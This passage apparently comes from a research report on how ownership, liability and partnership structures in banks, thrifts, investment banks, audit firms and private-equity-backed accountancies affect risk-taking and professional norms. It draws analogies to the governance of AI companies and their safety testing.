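Aldunate (2021) conjectured that the effect of double liability came mainly from managers and directors, who often owned a lot of their banks' stock. Shareholders who had no part in running a bank also had to pay, often when they were already in financial trouble. Their resentment helped end double liability after 1933.

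### Savings and loans that issued shares

Ownership structure, like personal liability, can change what people stand to gain from taking risks. A savings and loan association, or thrift, lends mainly to house buyers. In a mutual thrift, the depositors are the nominal owners but have no shares to sell. Many American mutuals converted into shareholder-owned companies. Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that these conversions were associated with riskier investments and more variable profits. Thrifts with shareholders also had more variable profits than mutuals from 1982 to 1988.

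In *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting* (1997), Esty followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One adopted a riskier strategy only after it converted to stock ownership. It paid its controlling shareholders significant sums before it eventually failed.

Two decades later, between 2007 and 2013, 11.5% of small thrifts with shareholders failed, compared with 2.3% of mutuals. These figures come from *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025), which studied about 1,160 thrifts. Thrifts with shareholders had increased their lending to property developers more during the boom, and this was the only kind of lending that predicted failure. Mutuals still failed less often after the researchers accounted for local economic conditions and differences in the thrifts' finances.

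The manager of a mutual thrift owns no shares that would rise in value if a gamble succeeded. Depositors rarely vote and nobody can launch a takeover, so she is likely to keep her job unless the thrift gets into serious trouble. She therefore has good reason to be cautious even without personal liability. The same job security lets bad managers stay and overpay themselves, which was the main complaint about mutuals in the 1960s, when few thrifts were failing.

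The thrift studies are weaker evidence than the wedding-date comparison because thrifts chose whether to convert from mutual to stock ownership. Managers who already planned to grow fast and take risks would have wanted to raise money from shareholders to do so. Mutuals also tend to hold more capital because they have difficulty raising it in an emergency.

### Audit firms that protected their partners

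Britain first allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships in 2001. In the old partnerships, if a lawsuit exhausted the firm's money, even partners who had never worked for the client could lose their homes. In a limited liability partnership, the partner who did the negligent work could still lose her home, but her colleagues could lose only what they had in the firm.

Switching to limited liability gave audit partners less reason to check one another but more reason to be careful with their own audits, because doing them properly would now protect them. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets* (Lennox and Li, 2012) examined 95 firms, 38 of which switched, and almost 393,000 of their audits between 1999 and 2008.

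They found no fall in audit quality. Auditors who had switched were as willing as before to issue opinions warning of problems. Their clients' accounts showed no more signs of manipulated earnings. The firms did not lose market share or have to cut their fees.

The partners did take more risk once their homes were safe, by accepting riskier clients. The share of fees from publicly traded companies, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 6% around the time of the switch. The average client also had more debt.

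There are several possible reasons why quality held up:

- Lennox and Li thought reputation was probably important. Clients did not leave or demand lower fees, which fits this view, but it would also fit if clients could not judge the quality of an audit or did not much want a strict one.
- Partners still had a lot to lose. In the 21 firms with figures, the average partner's stake was mostly between £100,000 and £400,000, and partners did not withdraw this money after the switch.
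- British regulation and courts may have kept standards up. In China, where such institutions were weaker, auditors with unlimited liability issued more warnings than those in limited liability corporations. But those corporations also protected the negligent partner, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.
- Insurance already paid for ordinary mistakes. The accountants' professional body, ICAEW, required every firm to have cover of at least £1.5 million, although the largest firms could not get enough for the largest claims. A partner's house was at risk only in the rare case that exhausted both the insurance and the firm.

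The last point also limits what the study could detect. Its measures capture routine leniency across thousands of audits, and would not have shown a small rise in the chance of one disastrous audit. The firms also chose whether to switch, and those that expected their standards to slip or their clients to object may not have switched.

The audit results are compatible with those from New England because the laws protected different people. The marriage laws protected the man who decided which loans to make, and he took more risk. The British law protected the colleagues of the person who made the mistake, and audit quality did not measurably change. Together, the results give fairly strong support for putting the decision-maker's own wealth at risk, but little support for making colleagues liable for one another's mistakes.

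### How much carries over to AI companies

A New England bank president who had invested $10,000 could lose another $10,000, comparable to what he might hope to gain from risky lending. At an AI company, both the harm and the gain could be far larger. Suppose a founder worth $20 billion expects an early release to add $2 billion to his fortune, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs him everything. His expected gain is $1.98 billion and his expected loss is $200 million. Even with unlimited liability, only a strong fear of ruin would stop him. His fortune might also cover only a fraction of the damage.

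Collecting the money would also be harder after an AI accident, because the victims would first have to prove what caused it. A bank's failure was obvious, and the regulator billed the shareholders, yet it collected only 41% of the $6.8 million it demanded in the 1870s. Rich defendants can also transfer assets to relatives before a court rules against them. Richard Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers until it collapsed in 2008, sold a $13.5 million Florida house to his wife for $100 the following year, according to VoxEU.

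Depositors in the 1870s were uninsured and could withdraw their money. They apparently had some idea which banks to avoid, because banks with protected presidents lost about 7% more of their deposits in the panic of 1873. A stranger harmed by an AI system has no money in the company to withdraw. The thrifts of the 1980s are a closer comparison, since federal insurance gave depositors little reason to worry about risk and others paid for the failures. If outsiders cannot restrain a company, what its managers personally stand to gain or lose probably matters more.

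The thrift evidence is also useful because AI companies' staff are not normally liable for accidents. An engineer could lose the value of her shares but not her house, so her position is closer to that of a thrift's shareholder than to that of a New England bank president. Reducing what managers can gain from a gamble, as mutual ownership did, does not require a court to recover money from them afterwards.

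Making engineers personally liable could discourage them from reporting their own mistakes, which Reason's just culture is meant to prevent. This did not happen among the New England bankers, where the men with more to lose admitted bad loans sooner. But a president who owned much of his bank could limit his losses by admitting bad loans early, while an engineer who reports her own error might only give others evidence against her.

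## Investment banks before and after they sold shares to the public

Investment banks help companies sell shares and bonds, advise them on mergers and trade securities on their own account. In 1970 nearly all the big Wall Street investment banks were partnerships or private companies owned by a few insiders. By 2000 nearly all of them had outside shareholders. Critics have blamed the change of ownership for bankers' mistreatment of clients and for the risks that ruined several banks in 2008. The timing makes this plausible, but computers and rapid growth also transformed the banks over the same period.

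### How the partnerships ended

Until 1970 the New York Stock Exchange did not let its members sell shares in themselves to the public. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette was the first member to do so, according to Financial History (2025). Merrill Lynch followed in 1971, and Dean Witter and E.F. Hutton in 1972. These firms had large networks of brokers serving ordinary investors, and by the end of the decade every other major bank with such a network had gone public too.

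Banks that dealt mainly with companies and big investors stayed private longer. Salomon Brothers sold itself in 1981, and *Behind the Salomon Brothers buyout* (Kinkead, 1981) reported that the firm's 62 general partners got just ten days' notice. Morgan Stanley went public in 1986. A year later, Goldman Sachs and Lazard were the only major banks of this type without public shareholders or a publicly owned parent. Goldman went public in 1999.

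Morrison and Wilhelm explained these waves by changes in technology. In the 1960s, brokers still completed each trade by exchanging paper certificates, and the number of shares traded daily nearly quadrupled in ten years. Merrill Lynch bought computers to handle the paperwork, but many firms could not keep up, and about 160 members of the Exchange had to merge or dissolve. Computers were expensive, and a partnership had to raise most of its capital from its partners. Admitting more partners could bring in capital, but it also gave each partner less reason to train juniors and watch colleagues. The firms with the most paperwork had the most to gain from new capital, and they went public first. In the 1980s, cheaper computing and financial engineering made large-scale trading more profitable, and the trading firms went public too.

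Morrison and Wilhelm supported their account with a new set of statistics on the partnerships. Morrison, Schenone and colleagues, in *Investment-Banking Relationships*, later reported figures from the same line of research, including partners' length of service at eight banks. The partnerships had once been tiny. In 1960 seven of the eight had between 20 and 45 partners, who often sat close together or even in the same room. (Merrill Lynch had 93.) Much of the change came before the banks floated:

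| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average years served as a partner, eight banks | 14.7 in 1957 | 7.6 in 1970 |
| Partners at Morgan Stanley, which floated in 1986 | 67 in 1981 | 125 in 1985 |
| Morgan Stanley's capital | $204 million in 1981 | $672 million in 1985 |
| Share of Morgan Stanley's revenue from trading on its own account | 7% in 1981 | 13% in 1985 |

The fall in partners' average length of service is less dramatic than it looks, because the average counts the years each partner has served so far. Admitting new partners lowers it even if nobody leaves. For example, if 20 partners averaging 15 years' service admit 20 new ones, the average drops to 7.5 years. A generation of older partners also retired in the 1960s, and the banks had groomed few successors after the war.

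If technology led the banks both to grow and to go public, their conduct might have changed even without outside shareholders. While it was still private, Morgan Stanley nearly doubled the share of its revenue that came from trading on its own account. An AI developer might likewise become less careful after going public to pay for computing power, but the race for computing power could have caused both changes.

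### Whether clients stayed loyal

The partnerships claimed to put their clients first. If the banks stopped doing so, their clients should have become more willing to leave. Morrison and colleagues used data on about 63,000 share and bond sales between 1933 and 2007 to measure how much of each client's business over the previous ten years had gone to the same bank. In 1959 Goldman Sachs had handled about 98% of its clients' sales by value, and the average for the top 30 banks was over 80%. By 2009 the average was about 50%. Clients' attachment to their banks weakened most in the 1970s, when the brokerage firms were going public, and again sharply in the 1990s.

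But clients' loyalty did not necessarily mean that banks treated them well. In 1940 government investigators alleged that the banks followed "an unwritten code", under which a bank that had once sold a company's securities had a right to all its future business. The Justice Department sued 17 banks in 1947 for conspiring to monopolise the trade, but a judge dismissed the case. Some of clients' later disloyalty was probably healthy competition. Better information also let companies judge a bank's work for themselves, so they had less need to trust the bank.

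A change that follows a bank's sale of shares to the public may have another cause, as Goldman's relationship with the carmaker Ford shows. Goldman was Ford's only investment bank from 1955 until 2000, the year after Goldman went public. The arrangement ended because Ford's treasurer threatened to give the company's bond sales to commercial banks unless Goldman also provided a line of credit. Congress had removed the last restrictions on commercial banks' entry into this business in 1999.

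In *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships*, Chen, Morrison and colleagues (2018) used 16,280 share and bond sales between 1960 and 1998 to try to measure what made clients leave their banks. They recorded whether each client had switched banks since its previous sale. The proportion that switched rose from 21% in 1970 to 60% in 1988. The researchers suspected that clients had less reason to trust large, complicated banks because those banks had more trouble controlling their own staff.

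A simple comparison did not support this, because banks with more capital were no more likely to lose clients. But successful banks may both grow and keep their clients, which would hide any harm from growth. The researchers therefore estimated the part of each bank's size that they could attribute to when its partners had joined. They reasoned that partners who joined when computing was cheap would be readier to adopt new technology and expand. On this measure, a bank with 10% more capital was about 2 to 4 percentage points more likely to lose a client. The method assumes that the partners' joining dates affected clients only through the bank's size and complexity, which is questionable because newer partners may also have known their clients for less time.

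Chen and colleagues also compared the two years before a bank changed its ownership with the two years from the change onwards. Clients became about 12 to 13 points more likely to switch. This comparison does not isolate the effect of flotation, because the researchers also counted takeovers and large private investments as ownership changes. They dated Goldman's change to 1986, when it raised money from a Japanese bank, 13 years before it floated. They also did not hold the bank's size constant in this comparison, so the increase includes any effect of the growth that new capital paid for.

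Lazard remained a private partnership throughout the study, while First Boston had public shareholders from the start. Clients switched away from each about 50% of the time, compared with 31% at William Blair, a smaller private partnership. These averages do not adjust for the kinds of clients each bank served, but they do not suggest that legal form mattered more than size. On mission retention, there is moderate evidence that growth weakened the banks' ties to their clients and little evidence that selling shares had a separate effect.

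### Goldman Sachs

Because Goldman went public so late, its history makes it easier to tell the effects of growth from those of public ownership. From 1869 to 1986 its partners were liable for all its debts, except for a few years in the 1920s when it had a different legal form. *How Goldman Sachs became a household name* (Sloan, 2014) explains that partners could not withdraw much of their capital until they left, and then only over several years. Partners also stayed for a long time; the five who were there in 1934 served for an average of 37 years.

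In 1986 Goldman's partners limited their liability to what they had in the firm. The same year they accepted $500 million from Sumitomo Bank, when their own capital was around $1 billion. Goldman had therefore given up two of the main features of the old partnership, unlimited liability and reliance on the partners' own money, 13 years before it had public shareholders.

Goldman's partners considered going public in the late 1960s, in 1971 (when they even printed new business cards) and in 1986 before voting for it in 1998. According to Goldman Sachs, the prospectus gave three reasons: to get permanent capital for growth, to spread ownership among employees and to pay for acquisitions with shares. Permanent capital mattered because retiring partners eventually withdrew their money, whereas shareholders who want to leave sell their shares to someone else and the money stays in the firm.

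The partners also had a self-interested reason to go public. On the first day of trading, 221 people at Goldman held shares worth about $18.5 billion, an average of $84 million each. Earlier generations had waited until retirement for their money and left a partnership to their successors. This fits fairly well with Levin and Tadelis's theory, in which senior partners sell the firm at their juniors' expense, although Goldman's juniors also received shares.

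Goldman still gives the title of partner to about 420 senior employees, who get higher pay, special investment opportunities and access to top executives. Their combined holding has fallen from about 60% of the company to roughly 5%, according to Breakingviews' *Goldman's partnership is too much of a good thing* (2023). A $1 billion loss costs each partner about $2.7 million if 221 partners share 60% of the company equally, but only about $120,000 if 420 share 5%. Some partners own far more than the average, but the typical partner now has much less reason to worry about a colleague's bad trade.

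Bonuses have replaced some of this incentive. Roy Smith, a former partner, explained in NYU Stern's *Prof. Roy Smith on author Steven Mandis's suggestion* that partners received bonuses tied to pre-tax earnings and had to pay part of any regulatory fine. That gives them a shared interest in avoiding misconduct that regulators will discover. But before the banks went public, a partner could lose a whole career's savings, and a fine that comes out of bonuses will usually cost much less.

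The partners also kept some influence over management. In 2023 they complained about the losses of Goldman's new consumer bank, and the chief executive, David Solomon, gradually dismantled it. They objected partly because the losses left less money for everyone else, and some thought that credit cards were beneath the firm. It is unclear whether they would have fought as hard against a profitable business that harmed outsiders.

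### Many small compromises

Steven Mandis worked at Goldman from 1992 to 2004, then studied the firm for a doctorate in sociology and turned his research into the book *What Happened to Goldman Sachs*. He drew on his own experience, interviews and company documents. At first he believed that going public had changed the firm, but he came to attribute much of the change to "organizational drift", which began with Goldman's rapid growth in the 1980s.

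Organisational drift happens when people under pressure to grow and compete make a series of small compromises, each of which seems reasonable compared with the last, without ever deciding to abandon the original standard. Mandis thought that Goldman had gone from asking whether something was ethical to asking whether it was legal. The executives in charge did not think they were giving anything up. In their first letter to the new shareholders, which Mandis discussed in O'Reilly's *Signs of Organizational Drift*, they wrote that everything could change except the firm's values, which included putting clients first.

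The order of events partly supports Mandis. From 1978 to 1989 Goldman almost always refused to advise companies attempting hostile takeovers, which cost it fees but reassured clients who feared becoming targets. It dropped this policy ten years before it went public. In the month it went public, Goldman also managed the sale of shares in the online toy retailer eToys. According to Morrison and Wilhelm, the settlement of a later lawsuit indicated that Goldman had demanded kickbacks from investors who received those shares. New shareholders could hardly have changed Goldman's habits within a few weeks.

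An account of one firm by a former employee cannot establish how much each cause contributed. Mandis knew how the story had turned out, and people tend to remember the past as more honourable than it was. Sloan doubted that Goldman's ethical standards had ever been higher. He thought incentives were a simpler explanation, since the partners were careful when they could lose everything and less careful once they could sell their shares. The two accounts are compatible, because limiting the partners' liability in 1986 could have made the later compromises easier to accept.

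An AI company could drift in much the same way without a change of owner. It might shorten a test from six weeks to five because a rival is about to release a model, and then treat five weeks as normal. A few releases later, the test might take two weeks, although nobody proposed cutting it by two-thirds.

### Flotation and the crisis of 2008

Michael Lewis, a writer who had worked at Salomon, argued in a 2008 essay that no bank owned by its employees would have let its leverage reach 35 to 1 or held $50 billion of risky mortgage securities. *Turning Wall Street Partnerships Into Corporations* (2008) reproduces part of the essay. Leverage is a firm's assets divided by its capital, so at 35 to 1, a fall of less than 3% in the value of the assets would wipe out the owners.

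Goldman's accounts contradict the first half of this claim. In November 1998, when it was still a partnership, Goldman had about $217 billion of assets and $6.3 billion of partners' capital, a ratio of 34 to 1. In 2007, when it was a public company, the ratio was about 26 to 1. The comparison is crude because some assets are much safer than others and because, as GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* points out, the ratio leaves out risks from derivatives that are not on the balance sheet. By 1998 the partners also no longer risked losing their houses if the firm failed. Even so, Goldman had borrowed almost as heavily as Lewis thought impossible while it was still owned mostly by its employees.

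The second half of the claim is more convincing. Goldman's partners could not have held $50 billion of risky mortgage securities in 1998, because a 13% fall in the securities' value would have used up all the firm's capital. Selling shares to the public let banks raise enough money to make much bigger bets, so their failures could do more damage to everyone else. This would be true even if public shareholders were no more reckless than partners.

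The 2008 crisis cannot be used to compare public and private banks directly because no large Wall Street partnership was left. Among the public banks, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch sold themselves to commercial banks, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley survived with government support. Merrill had been public for 37 years by then, so if going public made it reckless, the effect took a long time to appear. Some of the people running these banks still held shares in them and lost fortunes when the price fell.

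Selling shares to the public may also have made the banks more fragile once the crisis began. James Surowiecki of The New Yorker, quoted in *Michael Lewis on the end of Wall Street* (2008), compared a bank's share price to a minute-by-minute referendum on its health. Investment banks depended on loans they had to renew constantly, and a plunging share price could frighten lenders away. A partnership has no share price to alarm its lenders, although they may also take longer to discover that it is in trouble.

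Partnerships had taken reckless risks of their own:

- In 1928 Goldman's partners, who then had unlimited liability, launched an investment fund called the Goldman Sachs Trading Corporation and sold its shares to the public at $104. By 1932 the shares were worth less than $2.
- Many of the firms that collapsed in the late 1960s were partnerships that had accepted more trades than their back offices could process. Their partners' own money was at risk, but they kept taking orders.
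- The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was private, and its partners had invested much of their own wealth in it. It began 1998 with leverage of more than 25 to 1 and lost over $4 billion within months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had to organise a rescue by other banks.

These cases show that owning the firm does not reliably make people careful, particularly when they are overconfident or when outsiders bear the loss, but not how often partnerships were reckless compared with public companies. The comparisons of New England bankers and of Depression-era bank shareholders are much better evidence on risk-taking, and they suggest that personal liability restrains it. The history of Wall Street also shows that outside capital lets a firm make larger bets, but it provides little evidence that selling shares made bankers more willing to take risks.

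### Whether colleagues enforced the rules

Partners who sat in the same room could easily watch one another, and they expected to stay together for decades. Staff turnover at Goldman was only about 2% a year in the partnership era, according to Euromoney's *The all-round magic of Goldman Sachs*. Such partners would plausibly confront a colleague who endangered the firm, but nobody counted how often they did, and private firms had little reason to publicise the misconduct they found.

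Salomon's record after it gave up its partnership is better documented. In 1991 the firm admitted breaking the rules in five auctions of US Treasury bonds and fraudulently using its customers' names (Lewis, 1991, *The Judgement of Salomon*). Senior executives had learned of one false bid in April but did not tell the authorities until August. Warren Buffett, whose company was Salomon's largest shareholder, then took over as chairman. He told managers to report any legal or moral failure directly to him and gave them his home telephone number. Here an outside owner enforced a standard that the firm's executives had not. But Buffett was unusual in having both a large stake and the time to intervene, and he acted only after the scandal had come out.

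Goldman had its own failure of this kind as a public company. Tim Leissner, a senior banker at the centre of the fraud at the Malaysian state fund 1MDB, claimed that hiding things from the compliance department was "very much in line" with the firm's culture. He had an obvious motive to spread the blame. Morrison and Wilhelm still took his claim as a sign that Goldman had not reconciled the culture of its relationship bankers with that of the bankers who designed and traded complex products.

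Of the three outcomes, norm enforcement has the weakest evidence here, because nobody has comparable records of how colleagues behaved before and after a bank went public. Size probably matters at least as much as legal form, because 420 partners spread across a global bank can see little of one another's work, whoever owns its shares.

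## Advertising, consulting and accounting firms under outside owners

Partnerships and listed companies have competed side by side in advertising, consulting and accounting, so researchers can compare firms under different owners in the same year. In this respect, these industries are easier to study than investment banking, where researchers compare a bank with its own past. But partnerships rarely publish their profits, so the main comparisons rely on revenue figures from industry surveys.

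### Three comparisons of ownership

Greenwood, Deephouse and Li (2007) found that among large consulting firms, partnerships and private corporations outperformed public companies. Partnerships did no better than private corporations, which suggests that having public shareholders mattered more than the legal form. Von Nordenflycht (2007) found that public ownership did no harm at large advertising agencies, although smaller agencies did worse under it. Pickering (2012), in *Partnership Versus Public Ownership of Accounting Firms*, reviewed both studies and added a comparison of accounting firms.

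| Study | Firms compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwood, Deephouse and Li | Large consulting firms | Revenue per professional | Public companies did worse than partnerships and private corporations |
| Von Nordenflycht | Advertising agencies | Revenue growth over three years | Public ownership did no harm at large agencies but held back small and medium-sized ones |
| Pickering | Two listed accounting firms and ten partnerships in Australia | Revenue growth and revenue per person | The listed firms grew far faster but earned less per person |

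The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Greenwood and colleagues chose revenue per professional because it tracked profit at the public consulting companies. Von Nordenflycht chose growth because it tracked profit margins at the public advertising agencies, while revenue per employee did not. Both had to assume that their measure also tracked profit in partnerships, whose profits they could not see.

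Listed firms tend to look better when measured by growth, because they can buy other firms with their own shares. The same purchases can make their revenue per person look too low. Suppose a firm starts the year with 100 people, buys another firm halfway through and ends the year with 200. If each person brings in $100,000 a year, the firm's revenue for the year is $15 million. Dividing that by the year-end headcount of 200 gives $75,000 per person, although nobody has become less productive.

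WHK, one of the two listed firms in Pickering's data, increased its revenue more than thirtyfold between 1999 and 2005, while the partnerships roughly doubled theirs. In 2005 it earned about A$106,000 per person, compared with A$139,000 at the average partnership. Using average instead of year-end staff numbers raised WHK's figure by 5% to 33%, depending on the year, but still left it near the bottom of the group. WHK also served individuals and small businesses, who probably paid lower fees for work that lower-paid staff could do.

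Revenue per person did not distinguish a sound firm from a failing one. In 2002 Stockford, the other listed firm, had slightly higher revenue per person than WHK. But it had up to 150 people at its head office, compared with fewer than 20 at WHK, and it lost A$124 million that year before collapsing in early 2003. A measure that does not reveal that a firm is failing is unlikely to show whether its accountants correct one another's mistakes.

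Firms also choose their owners for reasons that affect their results. *Determinants and Performance Effects of the Allocation of Ownership Rights* (2008), a study of 119 consulting firms, found that ownership depended on a firm's capital needs, risk and size, and on how standardised its services were. A firm that prepares routine tax returns, for example, may suit public shareholders and also earn less per person, without either causing the other.

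### RSM Tenon and the return to the stock market

The listed accounting firms have a poor survival record. Four of the five in Australia collapsed between 2000 and 2005, according to Pickering, who thought that the collapse of an accounting partnership was very rare. In Britain, three of the four that listed in the early 2000s had failed by 2013. (Partnerships can fail too. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.)

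Partners who sold their firms to listed companies told Pickering that they wanted capital for acquisitions and computers, and money to pay retiring colleagues. Escaping personal liability was not a major reason. Some firms also could not find juniors willing to pay up to $500,000 to become partners. Morrison and Wilhelm thought partners were careful because each generation had to train successors who would buy its stake, and a shortage of willing buyers undermines that arrangement.

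In 2000, RSM Tenon became the first British accounting firm to list, and it grew by buying other firms. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's accountancy regulator, later investigated its accounts. According to the FRC's *Particulars of Fact and Acts of Misconduct* (2018), annual revenue rose from £160 million in 2008 to a reported £249 million in 2011, but pre-tax profit did not rise and net debt increased every year.

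The 2011 accounts contained basic errors. The company had set aside £4.8 million for that year's bonuses but had paid out £5.1 million by the time the directors signed the accounts. It had also raised £2 million by selling office equipment to a finance company and leasing it back, and had left the resulting debt off its balance sheet. Once the company corrected these and other errors, a pre-tax profit of £9.5 million became a loss of £1.5 million. The company lost £102 million the following year and went into administration, a form of insolvency, in 2013. Tax Journal (2013) reported that a rival, Baker Tilly, bought the main businesses and that about 2,300 staff kept their jobs.

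The FRC did not contend that the accounting misconduct caused RSM Tenon's collapse. Kissin and Foley (2025), in *The experiment is back*, blamed acquisitions that left the firm with more debt than it could service. The collapse is much stronger evidence that outside capital allowed the firm to make bigger bets, as happened on Wall Street, than that outside shareholders lowered its accountants' professional standards.

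RSM Tenon's own auditor, PwC, was a partnership and also did badly. Citi FM's *PwC fined 5m for misconduct in an audit* (2017) reported that the FRC found five instances of misconduct in PwC's audit of the 2011 accounts, including its work on the bonuses and a lease. The £5.1 million fine was the regulator's largest at the time. PwC's partners owned their firm and had a reputation to protect, but they still did not check the accounts properly.

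Another British firm, MHA, listed in April 2025 after deciding against a sale to private equity. Its partners sold only 36% of the firm for about £98 million. Its chief executive, Rakesh Shaunak, told Kissin and Foley that a range of public investors would put less pressure on the firm to maximise short-term earnings than a single private equity owner. According to MHA's *Preliminary Results*, revenue rose 12% to £251 million in the year to March 2026, and a little under half of that growth came from acquisitions. The firm had £25 million more cash than debt, so it has so far avoided RSM Tenon's main problem. These figures do not measure audit quality.

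### How private equity buys into an audit firm

Private equity funds buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them a few years later. They used to make 10 to 20 deals a year in European accounting, but made about 100 in 2023 and 200 in 2024, according to Accountancy Europe's *Beyond Private Equity* (2025). In the United States, two of the ten largest accounting firms, Baker Tilly and Grant Thornton, announced the sale of controlling stakes in early 2024. A year later, fewer than half of the 20 largest American firms below the Big Four were traditional partnerships.

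Most of these deals do not involve audits of large public companies. *Audit Quality*, an analysis by the International Federation of Accountants with data to September 2026, counted 46 firms that audit listed companies or other public-interest entities and have sold shares directly to private equity.

A fund cannot simply buy an audit firm. In the European Union, qualified auditors must hold most of the votes and most of the seats on the board, and American rules require licensed accountants to own a majority. The firm therefore goes through a restructuring:

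1. The firm splits in two. The audit practice stays in a partnership that licensed accountants own, and the tax and consulting work moves to a new company.
2. The fund buys a stake in the new company, often a controlling one. The audit partners usually keep shares in it as well.
3. The new company provides the audit firm with services such as computing, recruitment and marketing, and charges for them under a long-term agreement.

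The two businesses usually share a brand and a website, so clients may notice little change. The investors have no ownership or governance rights in the audit practice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Private Equity Has Closer Ties to Companies Auditors Than Ever Before* (2024). The rules also generally prevent the firm from auditing its investors or the funds they manage, but are less specific about the other companies those investors own.

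Money can still influence the audit partners. Suppose the fund expects to sell the new company for 12 times its annual profit, and one audit client adds $500,000 a year to that profit. Losing the client would reduce the sale price by $6 million. An audit partner who owns 1% of the company would lose $60,000 if her strictness drove the client away. With the same share of an ordinary partnership, she would lose $5,000 a year for as long as she stayed, and she would probably still be there if a lenient audit led to a scandal.

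Some partners will probably not have to wait for a sale to get cash from their stakes. Baker Tilly's chief executive, Jeff Ferro, told Kissin and Foley that the company would probably borrow to pay its owners, so that partners would "get a taste of monetisation every couple of years". Tender offers similarly let staff at AI companies sell shares early.

The service agreement is another possible source of pressure. IFAC thinks a good one can protect audit partners from interference in budgets and staff pay, which implies that a bad one might not. Accountancy Europe is unsure whether these agreements always preserve auditors' independence in practice.

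American investors in audit firms are also typically not liable for the firms' mistakes. The partners who sign the audits still are, and the case of the New England bankers suggests that liability does the most good when it falls on the person making the decision. But under a badly drafted agreement, investors could influence how much time and money those partners have without being liable for the results.

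Private equity executives reply that an accounting firm's reputation is much of what they are paying for. A fund also has to find a buyer within a few years, which IFAC argues gives it a reason to maintain quality. The argument works only if the next buyer can tell a good audit practice from a careless one, which is difficult because a bad audit looks like a good one until the client gets into trouble.

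### Growth, concentration and fees

*Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025), the broadest study of these deals, links more than 3,600 private equity transactions between 1999 and 2024 to data on mergers, jobs and audit fees. After a private equity deal, firms hired more people, earned more from non-audit work and bought more firms in other states.

Audit fees also rose. The researchers studied audits of employee benefit plans, which American law requires and which are fairly standardised, so higher fees are less likely to reflect more complicated work. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds a comparison group whose fees moved in parallel with those of the group under study before the investment. If the two groups' fees diverge afterwards, the investment is a plausible cause.

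Higher fees could pay for more careful audits, or they could mean that clients have fewer firms to choose from. CPA Trendlines' *How PE Drives Billing Rates Higher* (2026) interpreted the results as signs of consolidation and pricing power. That explanation seems more natural for a standardised service, but fees alone are not enough to tell which is right.

Abramova and Barrios also found that private equity left fewer, larger employers competing for accountants. This could discourage accountants from enforcing norms, because one who falls out with her firm over a dishonest client would have fewer other firms to work for. An AI researcher who wants to work on the most advanced models has only a handful of possible employers.

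### Perceived and actual audit quality

Audit clients are fairly optimistic about private equity ownership of audit firms. In 2025 Source Global Research surveyed clients in the United States and Britain, and those who favoured more private equity ownership gave investment in technology as their main reason, followed by the new owners' greater incentive to deliver high-quality audits. In 2024 the main reason was that new owners would make auditors more responsive to clients' needs.

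Auditors who are responsive to clients do not necessarily serve the investors who rely on their audits. The client is the company being audited, and its managers may prefer an auditor who asks few questions.

In *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?*, Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl proposed to measure perceived and actual quality separately. To measure perceptions, they would check whether clients' share prices moved when their auditor announced a private equity deal. A fall would suggest that investors trusted the audits less, even if the audits had not changed.

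Researchers would measure actual audit quality by examining clients' accounts for signs of leniency. One sign is unusually large discretionary accruals, amounts that depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. Another is a suspicious tendency to report profits just above the previous year's. Suppose discretionary accruals rose from 4% to 6% of assets at clients of auditors with private equity money, and from 4% to 5% at other auditors' clients. The additional rise of one percentage point in the first group would be the estimated effect of the investment.

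The 2024 proposal covers seven accounting firms and contains no results. The researchers expected to leave out corrections to published accounts, one of the clearest signs of a bad audit, because too little time had passed for many to appear. A board member of the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, asked academics in *Audit Quality in a Changing World* to help study private equity and define audit quality. In 2026, the American Accounting Association was still inviting research on how private equity would change firms' culture and pay. Private equity's effect on actual audit quality therefore remains an open question.

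### Whether licensing can replace ownership

Enforcing norms can make a firm look worse on the measures in these studies. Suppose an audit partner refuses to approve a client's accounts, and the client takes its $2 million fee elsewhere. The firm's growth, profit and revenue per person all fall. If she had approved the accounts, the firm would have avoided those declines, at least until somebody discovered the problem. Comparing the earnings of partnerships and public companies therefore reveals very little about whether colleagues stop one another from breaking the rules.

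Licensing may sustain professional norms whoever owns the firm, because the duties belong to the individual accountant. Andrew Raynor was chief executive of RSM Tenon, a listed company, when he approved its faulty accounts. Because he was also a chartered accountant, the FRC could discipline him as a member of his professional body, and he agreed to pay £26,500, according to Accountancy Age's *PwC fined a record £5.1m by the FRC over RSM Tenon audit*.

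The evidence that licensing works is only suggestive. Lennox and Li found that British audit quality held up after partners gained protection from liability for their colleagues' mistakes, and regulation may be one reason. But all the firms in the study were regulated, so it had no unlicensed firms for comparison. PwC's auditors were also licensed, and they were fined six years after the year they had audited. Private equity has bought both licensed audit firms and unlicensed advisory practices, so researchers might eventually be able to run a better test if they can find a measure of conduct that applies to both.

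AI developers differ from accounting firms in ways that make the comparison less encouraging. In *What Is a Professional Service Firm?*, von Nordenflycht described the typical professional firm as one that relies on expert knowledge, needs little capital and employs members of an organised profession, and warned against confusing the effects of expertise with those of belonging to a profession. AI developers have the expertise, but they need enormous amounts of capital and their engineers have no licence comparable to an auditor's. An engineer who hides a failed safety test might lose her job, but no licensing body could stop another developer from hiring her, whereas an auditor who approves false accounts can lose the right to audit for any firm.

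An AI company could copy the accountants' split structure by putting its safety testers in a separate firm that investors could not control. Audit partners there answer to a regulator that can inspect their work and end their careers. Without a similar regulator, the testers would answer mainly to the company that paid for their computers and salaries.

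## Nonprofit and investor ownership in health care and foundation-owned companies

Researchers have measured what happens to patients when hospitals and nursing homes change owners, though nobody has yet established whether private equity makes audits worse. These sales are common in the United States, and government insurance records cover millions of patients, so researchers can count deaths, falls and infections before and after each sale. Patients have trouble judging the quality of care, much as users have trouble judging the safety of an AI model. Families tend to choose a nearby nursing home, and official quality ratings seem to have little effect on their choice.

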